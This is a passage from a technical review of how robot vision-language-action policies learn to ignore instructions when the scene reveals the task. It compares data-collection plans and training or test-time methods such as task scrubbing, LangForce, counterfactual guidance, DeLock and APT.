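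In a real-robot task of putting a fork in a container, a policy trained on L data succeeded in 59 of 90 unseen combinations when training also included BridgeData V2, a large earlier dataset, and in 28 without it. In two new kitchens, a policy trained on Stair data and BridgeData V2 succeeded in 31 of 40 trials, compared with 24 for L and 1 for a policy whose new data had no variation.

These results may not apply here because the features were all things the robot could see, such as the table's texture and height, and the instruction was not one of them. If one feature were the task and the other the scene, Diagonal would make the two completely redundant, which a collector wants to avoid.

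In *Scale Up Strategically*, Qi, Ye and colleagues (2026) cross two parts of an instruction, such as the color of a bun and the place to pick it up from. Each real-robot task had a 4 × 4 grid of instructions. On the bun task, their pattern, which covered only part of the grid, reached 54% success with 100 demonstrations, while random combinations reached 48% even with 200. With 100 demonstrations, it also beat full coverage by a wide margin. Qi and colleagues attribute this to full coverage leaving only about six demonstrations for each of the 16 instructions, too few to learn the movements.

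They also measured which parts of an instruction policies tend to neglect. In one test, training always paired each color with the same object. The robot then had to respond to "grasp the blue cup" when the table held only a blue star and a red cup. In the trials where π0.5 followed one word or the other, it followed the color about 79% of the time. Verbs and sizes generally had the least influence across the six policies tested, so they are good candidates for extra crossing when the budget is small.

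### A plan for four tasks and four scenes

Suppose a team has four scenes, A to D, and all four tasks are possible in each. The team can collect 240 demonstrations and splits them equally among the scene-task pairings it records. The fourth column gives H(g|scene), and the fifth gives the best score a policy could get on the recorded pairings without the instruction.

| Plan | Pairings | Demonstrations of each | Uncertainty left by the scene | Score without the instruction |
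|---|---|---|---|---|
| One task per scene | 4 | 60 | 0 bits | 100% |
| L: task 1 everywhere, all tasks in scene A | 7 | About 34 | 1.14 bits | 57% |
| Bridge: one task per scene, plus a fifth everywhere | 8 | 30 | 1 bit | 50% |
| Ring: tasks 1 and 2 in A, 2 and 3 in B, 3 and 4 in C, 4 and 1 in D | 8 | 30 | 1 bit | 50% |
| Three tasks per scene | 12 | 20 | 1.58 bits | 33% |
| Full crossing | 16 | 15 | 2 bits | 25% |

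On average, the L plan leaves more uncertainty about the task than the ring does, but all of it is in scene A. In the other three scenes, the policy can ignore the instruction and always do task 1. With the ring, the policy needs the instruction in every scene, and each task occurs in two scenes. The bridge also makes the instruction necessary in every scene, but tasks 1 to 4 each occur in only one scene.

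Including three of the four tasks in each scene is a sensible compromise if each task is missing from a different scene. The team can then test the policy on the four missing pairings, which combine familiar scenes and instructions in new ways. Including all four tasks in every scene gives a stronger training signal but leaves no such pairings to test, so the team would need a fifth scene.

Full crossing may also cost less than the number of pairings suggests. If arranging the scene is the slow part, the team can record every task in scene A before moving to scene B, and each plan then needs just four scenes. The order of recording within a scene matters more:

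1. Put every object needed for the planned tasks on the table, and scatter them.
2. Only then draw one of the planned instructions at random.
3. Record the demonstration, scatter the objects again and draw the next instruction.
4. Return to each scene on another day, so that the light and the background also vary.

The objects are arranged before the task is drawn, so nothing in the first image can depend on which of the scene's tasks the operator will perform. Scattering the objects also prevents the policy from inferring an object's position from its name. The demonstrations will be harder to learn from than ones with fixed layouts, and 20 per pairing may be too few for some skills.

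### Several tasks per scene on a larger scale

*LIBERO-X* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is a simulated dataset built around this idea. It has 100 scenes and 600 tasks, an average of six tasks per scene, compared with 2.6 in the original LIBERO. One kitchen scene, for example, has three colored bowls, a plate and a cabinet, and its instructions include closing a drawer and putting a particular bowl in it. If every scene had six equally common tasks, seeing the scene would leave 2.6 bits of uncertainty about the task.

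The five VLAs that Wang and colleagues trained on it still failed often. When object positions changed only slightly, π0.5 succeeded 65.2% of the time and the five models averaged 39.4%. Rearranging the scenes, including swapping targets with distractors, caused the largest drop between test levels, 12.7 points. At the hardest level, which also had new objects and reworded instructions, π0.5 succeeded 18.0% of the time.

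These scores don't show how much the extra tasks per scene helped, because no version of the dataset used one task per scene and kept everything else the same. OpenVLA-OFT scored 29.0% at the easiest level after training on LIBERO-X's 2,520 demonstrations, but 0.9% after training on more than 20,000 from LIBERO-Plus, which reuses the original LIBERO movements. The LIBERO-X demonstrations also resembled the test much more closely, which could account for most of that gap. LIBERO-X has about four demonstrations per task, so many failures may have come from a lack of skill rather than from ignoring the goal.

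### Impossible pairings and unknown cues

The necessary pairings don't always exist. In the work on balanced questions, people couldn't find a suitable second picture for 22% of the questions. Robot data collectors can likewise pair each scene only with the tasks it allows. Synthetic data carries an extra risk, since one model may generate an impossible task and another may produce a movement for it anyway, as with CAST's collisions.

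Cues that nobody has noticed are harder to deal with. A team that pairs every task with every table color may still overlook a shadow or a change of operator. Drawing the instruction at random after arranging the scene protects against these cues too, because the draw is independent of every feature of the scene.

Even when instructions are assigned at random, a small dataset can contain accidental links between details of the scene and the instruction. Suppose that each image has 1,000 independent yes-or-no details, and that a team records eight demonstrations, each with one of two instructions drawn at random. Each detail has a 2 in 256 chance of separating the instructions perfectly, so on average about eight details will do so by luck. With 20 demonstrations, the expected number falls to about 0.002.

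Random draws cannot change how an existing dataset was collected. In a simulator, an automatic search can look for the missing cases. Abdel Sadek and colleagues study training in which an adversary keeps choosing levels where the agent's reward falls furthest below the best possible. If the agent heads for the corner, the adversary chooses levels with the cheese elsewhere, so nobody has to know in advance that the corner was the cue. They prove that, with an ideal adversary, an agent trained to within ε of the optimum loses at most ε in reward on any mix of the available levels. Their practical versions were better than ordinary training at keeping the agent from learning the wrong goal, but they did not always succeed. The approach also needs a simulator that can produce the crossed levels and a reward that is correct in them.

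When several features vary, the team can make the instruction necessary without covering every combination. Four tasks, four tables, four camera positions and four kinds of lighting make 256 combinations, more than the 240 demonstrations in the plan above. The task only has to be independent of the other features, so the team can vary the tables, cameras and lighting as time allows and pick the task at random for each demonstration, which takes almost no extra work.

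## Training methods and architectures that strengthen the goal input

Re-recording existing robot datasets with several tasks per scene would be expensive, so several groups have changed how a policy learns from data in which the scene already reveals the task, or how it chooses actions after training. Because the recorded actions in such data can't teach the policy to rely on the goal input rather than the scene, these methods have to use task labels, knowledge from earlier training, a separately trained vision-only policy, or a correction made while the robot is running.

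### Same demonstrations, different networks

The choice of network strongly affects whether a policy takes the shortcut. In the LIBERO test by Gerigk and colleagues with two camera angles, π0 almost always took it and SmolVLA never did, although SmolVLA rarely completed the instructed task either.

To find the source of the difference, the researchers replaced only the vision-language model inside SmolVLA. The variant with PaliGemma, the model inside π0, was the most prone to shortcuts. The variant with Qwen2.5-VL also had a high shortcut rate, even though Qwen2.5-VL has the best average score of these models on general benchmarks. So a more capable vision-language model doesn't necessarily make a policy better at following instructions.

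They also developed a way to estimate shortcut use without running the robot. They take the network's last activations before it outputs an action, h, and compare them in a crossed case with two averages from familiar cases. One average, c_task, comes from cases with the same instruction. The other, c_scene, comes from cases with the same visual cue. The action margin is

m = (‖h − c_task‖ − ‖h − c_scene‖) / ‖c_task − c_scene‖.

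The margin is −1 if the activations h exactly match c_task, the average for the instructed task, and 1 if they exactly match c_scene, the average for the scene's usual task. If h is 3 units from c_task and 1 unit from c_scene, and the two averages are 4 units apart, the margin is (3 − 1)/4 = 0.5, so the policy is probably about to perform the scene's usual task.

Computing the margin requires only running the model on recorded first images, each paired with the other task's instruction. Across 21 combinations of model and camera setup, the ranking by margin was nearly the same as the ranking by shortcut rate (Kendall's τ = 0.83). That makes the margin an easy first check, although all 21 combinations involved the same two tasks.

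Attention knockout blocks the action-producing part of the network from using one source, such as the image or the instruction, at one layer at a time. Recomputing the margin after each block shows where the shortcut arises. In π0, SmolVLA and an older SmolVLA variant, the image pushed the early layers toward the scene's usual task. In SmolVLA, later layers used the instruction to undo most of that push. In the models prone to shortcuts, this correction was weak or went in the wrong direction.

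### Task scrubbing

Gerigk and colleagues propose task scrubbing, which makes the task harder to infer from the image. During training, a small classifier learns to predict the task from the average of the image features. A gradient-reversal layer flips the sign of the classifier's training signal before it reaches the image features, so the features change in ways that make the predictions worse. Meanwhile, the policy learns to reproduce the demonstrated actions as usual.

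The method adds task labels, plus a training term that depends on the network's internal features as well as its actions. It can therefore favor one of two policies that produce identical actions on the training data. The table shows the averages of three training runs, before and after scrubbing, for the most different camera angles:

| Policy | Shortcut rate | Success in crossed cases | Success in familiar cases |
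|---|---|---|---|
| SmolVLA | 0% → 0% | 10% → 73% | 62% → 74% |
| MiniVLA | 100% → 0% | 0% → 26% | 50% → 44% |
| π0 | 99% → 0% | 0% → 48% | 70% → 69% |
| π0.5 | 100% → 28% | 0% → 28% | 66% → 45% |

The π0.5 average hides a split. Scrubbing worked in two runs, but the third kept a shortcut rate of about 90%.

With the white and brown tables, π0's success in crossed cases rose from 0% to 62%, and its shortcut rate fell from 100% to 0%. π0.5 again did worse. It reached 39% in crossed cases, and its success in familiar cases fell from 97% to 57%. On the physical robot with the blue towel, SmolVLA's success in crossed cases rose from 47.5% to 92.5%.

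Scrubbing didn't remove the task from the image features, because linear probes trained afterward could still identify it consistently. The classifier's accuracy fell to chance or below, but with two tasks, reversing the answers of a classifier that is usually wrong makes it usually right. Gerigk and colleagues think scrubbing works because the image features keep changing during training, which leaves the instruction as the more stable guide. Their explanation fits these results, but they didn't test the effect of instability separately.

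SmolVLA's image encoder is normally frozen, so the researchers added a small trainable adapter that the reversed signal could change. The adapter itself may have contributed to the improvement by helping the model process the scene, since success in familiar cases also rose. The researchers report no results with the adapter but without scrubbing.

Penalizing the policy's attention to the image worked less well. Gerigk and colleagues measured how far the activations moved when they swapped the instruction and when they swapped the visual cue, and they call the instruction's part of the total the language share. The penalty raised this share above 90% in every model they evaluated, yet π0 still had a shortcut rate of 68%. A large language share therefore doesn't guarantee that the instruction determines the action.

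In these tests, the robot could ignore the misleading cue and still complete its task. In LIBERO's Object suite, the robot needs to see the arrangement that reveals the task, so scrubbing might damage useful information. No one has tested scrubbing there or with more than two tasks.

### LangForce

LangForce, the method by Lian and colleagues, adds an objective that connects actions to instructions. It passes information from the vision-language model to the action-producing part through 64 learned tokens, called action queries. Each token can draw only on what comes before it in the input, so the order determines what the queries contain:

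- In the vision-only branch, the order is image, queries, instruction. The queries can draw on the image but not on the instruction.
- In the full branch, the order is image, instruction, queries. The queries can draw on both.

Both branches learn to predict the demonstrated action, but the vision-only branch's action loss can't change the shared vision-language model. The robot uses only the full branch after training, so the method adds no computation at test time.

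The third part of the objective is meant to maximize a likelihood ratio,

log p(g|o,a) − log p(g|o),

which is large when the action makes the instruction much easier to guess than the scene alone does. With complete redundancy, both probabilities are 1 on every training pair, so the ratio is always 0 and the ideal objective has nothing to teach.

The version that Lian and colleagues actually train is different. It can be written as

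log p(g|o,q(o)) − [log p(g|o)],

where q(o) stands for the queries in the vision-only branch and training treats the term in brackets as a constant. The bracketed term therefore has no effect on the weights. The queries in that branch depend only on the image, so the demonstrator's action never enters the expression either. What remains rewards the network for predicting the instruction from the image. When redundancy is complete, a network can do this perfectly by recognizing the scene.

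Lian and colleagues warn that training a network to predict instructions from images can strengthen the shortcut. When they added this training separately to the ordinary policy, it barely helped. Their own term may work better because it passes through the queries, which also carry information to the part of the network that produces actions. This could teach the queries to represent the scene in a form that combines easily with words, but the experiments don't establish this.

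The complete method did improve results on SimplerEnv:

| Version | Average success |
|---|---|
| Ordinary policy | 55.2% |
| With instruction prediction added | 56.9% |
| With action queries only | 57.5% |
| With both branches, but no ratio term | 61.3% |
| Full LangForce | 66.5% |

About half of the 11-point gain came without the ratio term. The four SimplerEnv tasks also involve different objects, such as a spoon and a towel or a carrot and a plate, so a policy could tell them apart without the instruction. A physical test with four kinds of vegetables in the same scene is more informative. LangForce put the right vegetable in the basket in 97 of 120 trials, compared with 71 for the ordinary policy. But the training data for that test already paired one scene with four tasks, so the instructions weren't redundant.

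Xu and colleagues tested LangForce on LIBERO-PRO while evaluating their own method, *APT*. When the instruction named a different object in a familiar scene, LangForce succeeded in 21% of attempts on average and π0.5 in 1%. When objects swapped places and the instruction stayed the same, LangForce succeeded in 7% and π0.5 in 21%. Xu and colleagues suspect that LangForce relies too heavily on the instruction and so fails to adapt to a new layout. If so, its behavior would resemble looking up an object's location by name. The two policies also differ in their vision-language models and training data, so the contrast may have other causes.

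### Amplifying the instruction at test time

Counterfactual action guidance (CAG) leaves the trained policy alone and corrects its output. *When Vision Overrides Language*, which introduced the method, has the computer predict an action with the instruction, a_g, and another without it, a₀. The robot then carries out

a₀ + ω(a_g − a₀).

If the instruction shifts the planned movement 2 cm toward the ketchup, a guidance scale ω of 1.5 increases the shift to 3 cm, but guidance has no effect when the instruction doesn't change the movement.

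The prediction without an instruction can come from the same policy with a null prompt, which requires no extra training, or from a separate vision-only policy, which gives a cleaner estimate of the actions predicted from the scene alone.

*When Vision Overrides Language* tests both versions on LIBERO-CF, a set of 50 tasks that keep LIBERO's layouts but ask for something other than the usual task. Some ask for objects that had only been in the background, and some for objects absent from fine-tuning. The benchmark counts how often the robot completes the instructed task and how often it completes the original one:

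| Policy | Guidance | Completed the instructed task | Completed the original task |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | None | 0.4% | 78.6% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | Null prompt | 0.9% | 76.3% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | Vision-only policy | 2.1% | 41.0% |
| π0 | None | 9.6% | 45.0% |
| π0 | Null prompt | 9.6% | 27.6% |
| π0 | Vision-only policy | 10.4% | 25.8% |
| π0.5 | None | 13.2% | 60.9% |
| π0.5 | Null prompt | 16.8% | 43.5% |
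| π0.5 | Vision-only policy | 21.7% | 36.2% |

Guidance is much better at stopping the wrong task than at producing the right one, and it can't supply a skill that the policy lacks. When guided with the vision-only policy, π0.5 completed the original task 25 percentage points less often but the instructed one only 8.5 points more often. The gripper touched the requested object in 46% of attempts, so some of the remaining failures are near misses.

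Image generators often use similar guidance, and their developers usually prepare for it by deleting the text from some training examples. Doing the same with robot instructions reduced π0.5's success on the spatial tasks in LIBERO-CF from 24.4% to 3.7%. Examples without instructions may favor a policy that relies on the scene, as vague instructions can, which would explain the drop.

A test on a physical robot compared guidance with collecting a little more data. Each scene had 20 demonstrations of its main task and zero, one or two of each alternative. The totals below cover four alternative tasks with ten trials each:

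| Demonstrations of each alternative | π0.5 | π0.5 with guidance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 of 40 | 8 of 40 |
| 1 | 8 of 40 | 20 of 40 |
| 2 | 22 of 40 | 30 of 40 |

Two demonstrations per alternative task helped more than guidance alone, and combining the two worked best. For a team that can still use the robot, recording a few such demonstrations is probably the better first step.

### Keeping a policy steerable after fine-tuning

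Developers often fine-tune a general policy on about a hundred demonstrations of one task, all with the same instruction. H(g|o) is 0 because there is only one goal, so the new data can't train the policy to respond to any other. Any ability to follow other instructions has to be retained from earlier training.

Huang, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Lock-In*, propose a method called DeLock for this situation. During fine-tuning, it adds a penalty,

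λ‖θ_v − θ_v,pre‖²,

which keeps the image encoder's weights θ_v close to their values before fine-tuning. At test time, it uses the same kind of guidance as above, but compares the new instruction with the one from fine-tuning instead of with an empty prompt. For example, a policy fine-tuned on "put right cup to box" predicts movements for both "left" and "right", and DeLock amplifies the difference.

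They fine-tuned π0.5 separately on each of seven tasks, then kept the scene and changed the instruction. Three tasks required choosing another object, and four required acting in another place:

| Version | Another object | Another place | Original instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full DeLock | 55 of 60 | 51 of 80 | 136 of 140 |
| Without guidance | 50 of 60 | 0 of 80 | 137 of 140 |
| Without the penalty | 18 of 60 | 0 of 80 | 132 of 140 |
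| With a frozen image encoder | 43 of 60 | 25 of 80 | 120 of 140 |

The penalty alone was enough for most instructions that asked for a different object. In those tasks, the fine-tuning demonstrations had placed the target object all over the table, so the robot had already learned to reach many positions. When the new instruction required moving to a place that fine-tuning had never covered, the policy needed both the penalty and guidance. Freezing the encoder completely worked less well than letting it change a little.

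The method requires someone to know which fine-tuning instruction the policy is falling back on. Identifying it is trivial with one instruction but could be difficult with hundreds. Guidance also works only if the new instruction is meaningful. When Huang and colleagues misspelled "right plate" as "write plate", the robot went back to the left plate.

### Training the movements first

The policy that Xu and colleagues proposed in *Seeing to Act, Prompting to Specify* has two parts:

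π(a|o,g) ∝ p(a|o) L(g|o,a).

The prior, p(a|o), proposes actions that make sense in the scene. The likelihood, L(g|o,a), favors those that fit the instruction. For grasping, the prior is AnyGrasp, a model trained on other data to suggest grasps on many kinds of objects. Another network then chooses among these grasps, using features from CLIP, a pretrained model that matches images with text. This network gives more weight to the parts of the image that match the instruction.

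AnyGrasp can suggest grasping the butter even in a scene where every demonstration picked up the ketchup, so it adds options that redundant demonstrations lack. The weighting also ensures that the instruction changes the image features. But as with the branched driving networks, changing the features doesn't guarantee a different action. If each scene has only one task, the network that chooses a grasp can still learn to choose based on the scene alone.

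For movements after the grasp, they train a vision-only policy on half of the demonstrations, then add layers that receive the instruction and train those on the other half. They argue that the loss can fall further only if the new layers use language. But when they trained a classifier to predict the instruction from LIBERO images, the remaining entropy was only 1.6 × 10⁻⁹, so by their own bound, language can barely reduce the loss. Any error on the second half is more likely to come from imperfect movements, which the new layers can correct without relying on the words because they also receive image features.

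In the Object suite, the factorized policy succeeded in 10% of attempts when the instruction named a different object, compared with at most 1% for OpenVLA, π0 and π0.5.

*APT*, by Xu and colleagues, applies the idea to ordinary VLAs. The vision-language model stays frozen while the action-producing part first learns from images and actions without instructions. The researchers then add new layers and the instruction, and train the whole policy. A learned gate controls how strongly each layer of the vision-language model affects the action-producing part, so language can influence the actions gradually without overwriting the movements already learned.

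They tested the stages separately on a simulated task in which a robot picks up one of several objects and puts it in a container. The last column averages three tests with unfamiliar objects, containers or surroundings:

| Training | Familiar objects | Unfamiliar conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Everything together | 88% | 52% |
| Everything together, vision-language model protected | 90% | 46% |
| Movements first, vision-language model protected | 96% | 75% |
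| Movements first, then everything together | 98% | 78% |

"Protected" means errors in the actions can't change the vision-language model. Xu and colleagues blame poor instruction following partly on noisy updates to that model from an untrained action-producing part. In the second row, blocking the updates alone didn't help with unfamiliar conditions, which counts against this explanation. Training the movements first helped whether or not the updates were blocked, so the benefit seems to come mostly from a better-prepared action-producing part.

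This task picks the target at random from the objects in view, so its training data already make the instruction necessary. LIBERO-PRO is a harder test of redundancy. On it, the best version of *APT* averaged 28% success when the instruction named a different object and 27% when objects swapped places. Both rates are low, but *APT* didn't trade one ability for the other, as LangForce seemed to.

### Choosing a method

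None of these papers compares all six methods on the same policy and data, so a ranking by success rate would mean little. Their practical requirements are easier to compare:

| Method | Labels needed besides instructions | Cost at test time | Success on familiar tasks | Tests that changed the usual pairing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task scrubbing | A task label for every demonstration | None, apart from a small adapter in some models | Unchanged for π0, much lower for π0.5 | Yes, with two tasks at a time |
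| LangForce | None | None | Slightly higher on LIBERO (96.5% → 98.4%) | Yes, by Xu and colleagues |
| Counterfactual action guidance | None | 1.6 to 1.7 times the delay, up to 1.9 times the memory | About the same on a physical robot | Yes, on LIBERO-CF |
| DeLock | The fine-tuning instruction, at test time | Two predictions at every step of generating a movement | About the same | Yes, with seven tasks |
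| Factorized policy | None | A separate grasping model | About the same on LIBERO's Object suite | Yes, on LIBERO-PRO |
| *APT* | None | No second prediction | Higher in simulation | Yes, on LIBERO-PRO |

Guidance is the easiest method to try on a trained policy. It works only if the instruction already has some effect on the policy, so a team training a new policy could combine guidance with a method applied during training.

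The entry "None" in the second column is slightly misleading for guidance, because someone has to choose its strength. *When Vision Overrides Language* compared several values and chose 1.5 for π0 and π0.5 and 3 for OpenVLA-OFT. If the strength is too high, the robot's movements become inaccurate. Gerigk and colleagues chose the strength of scrubbing for each model and setting based on success in crossed cases, and the values ranged from 0.175 to 12. They know of no reliable way to choose it from familiar cases alone. A team with no crossed demonstrations for training would therefore still need some crossed cases for tuning, and separate ones to test whether the method worked.
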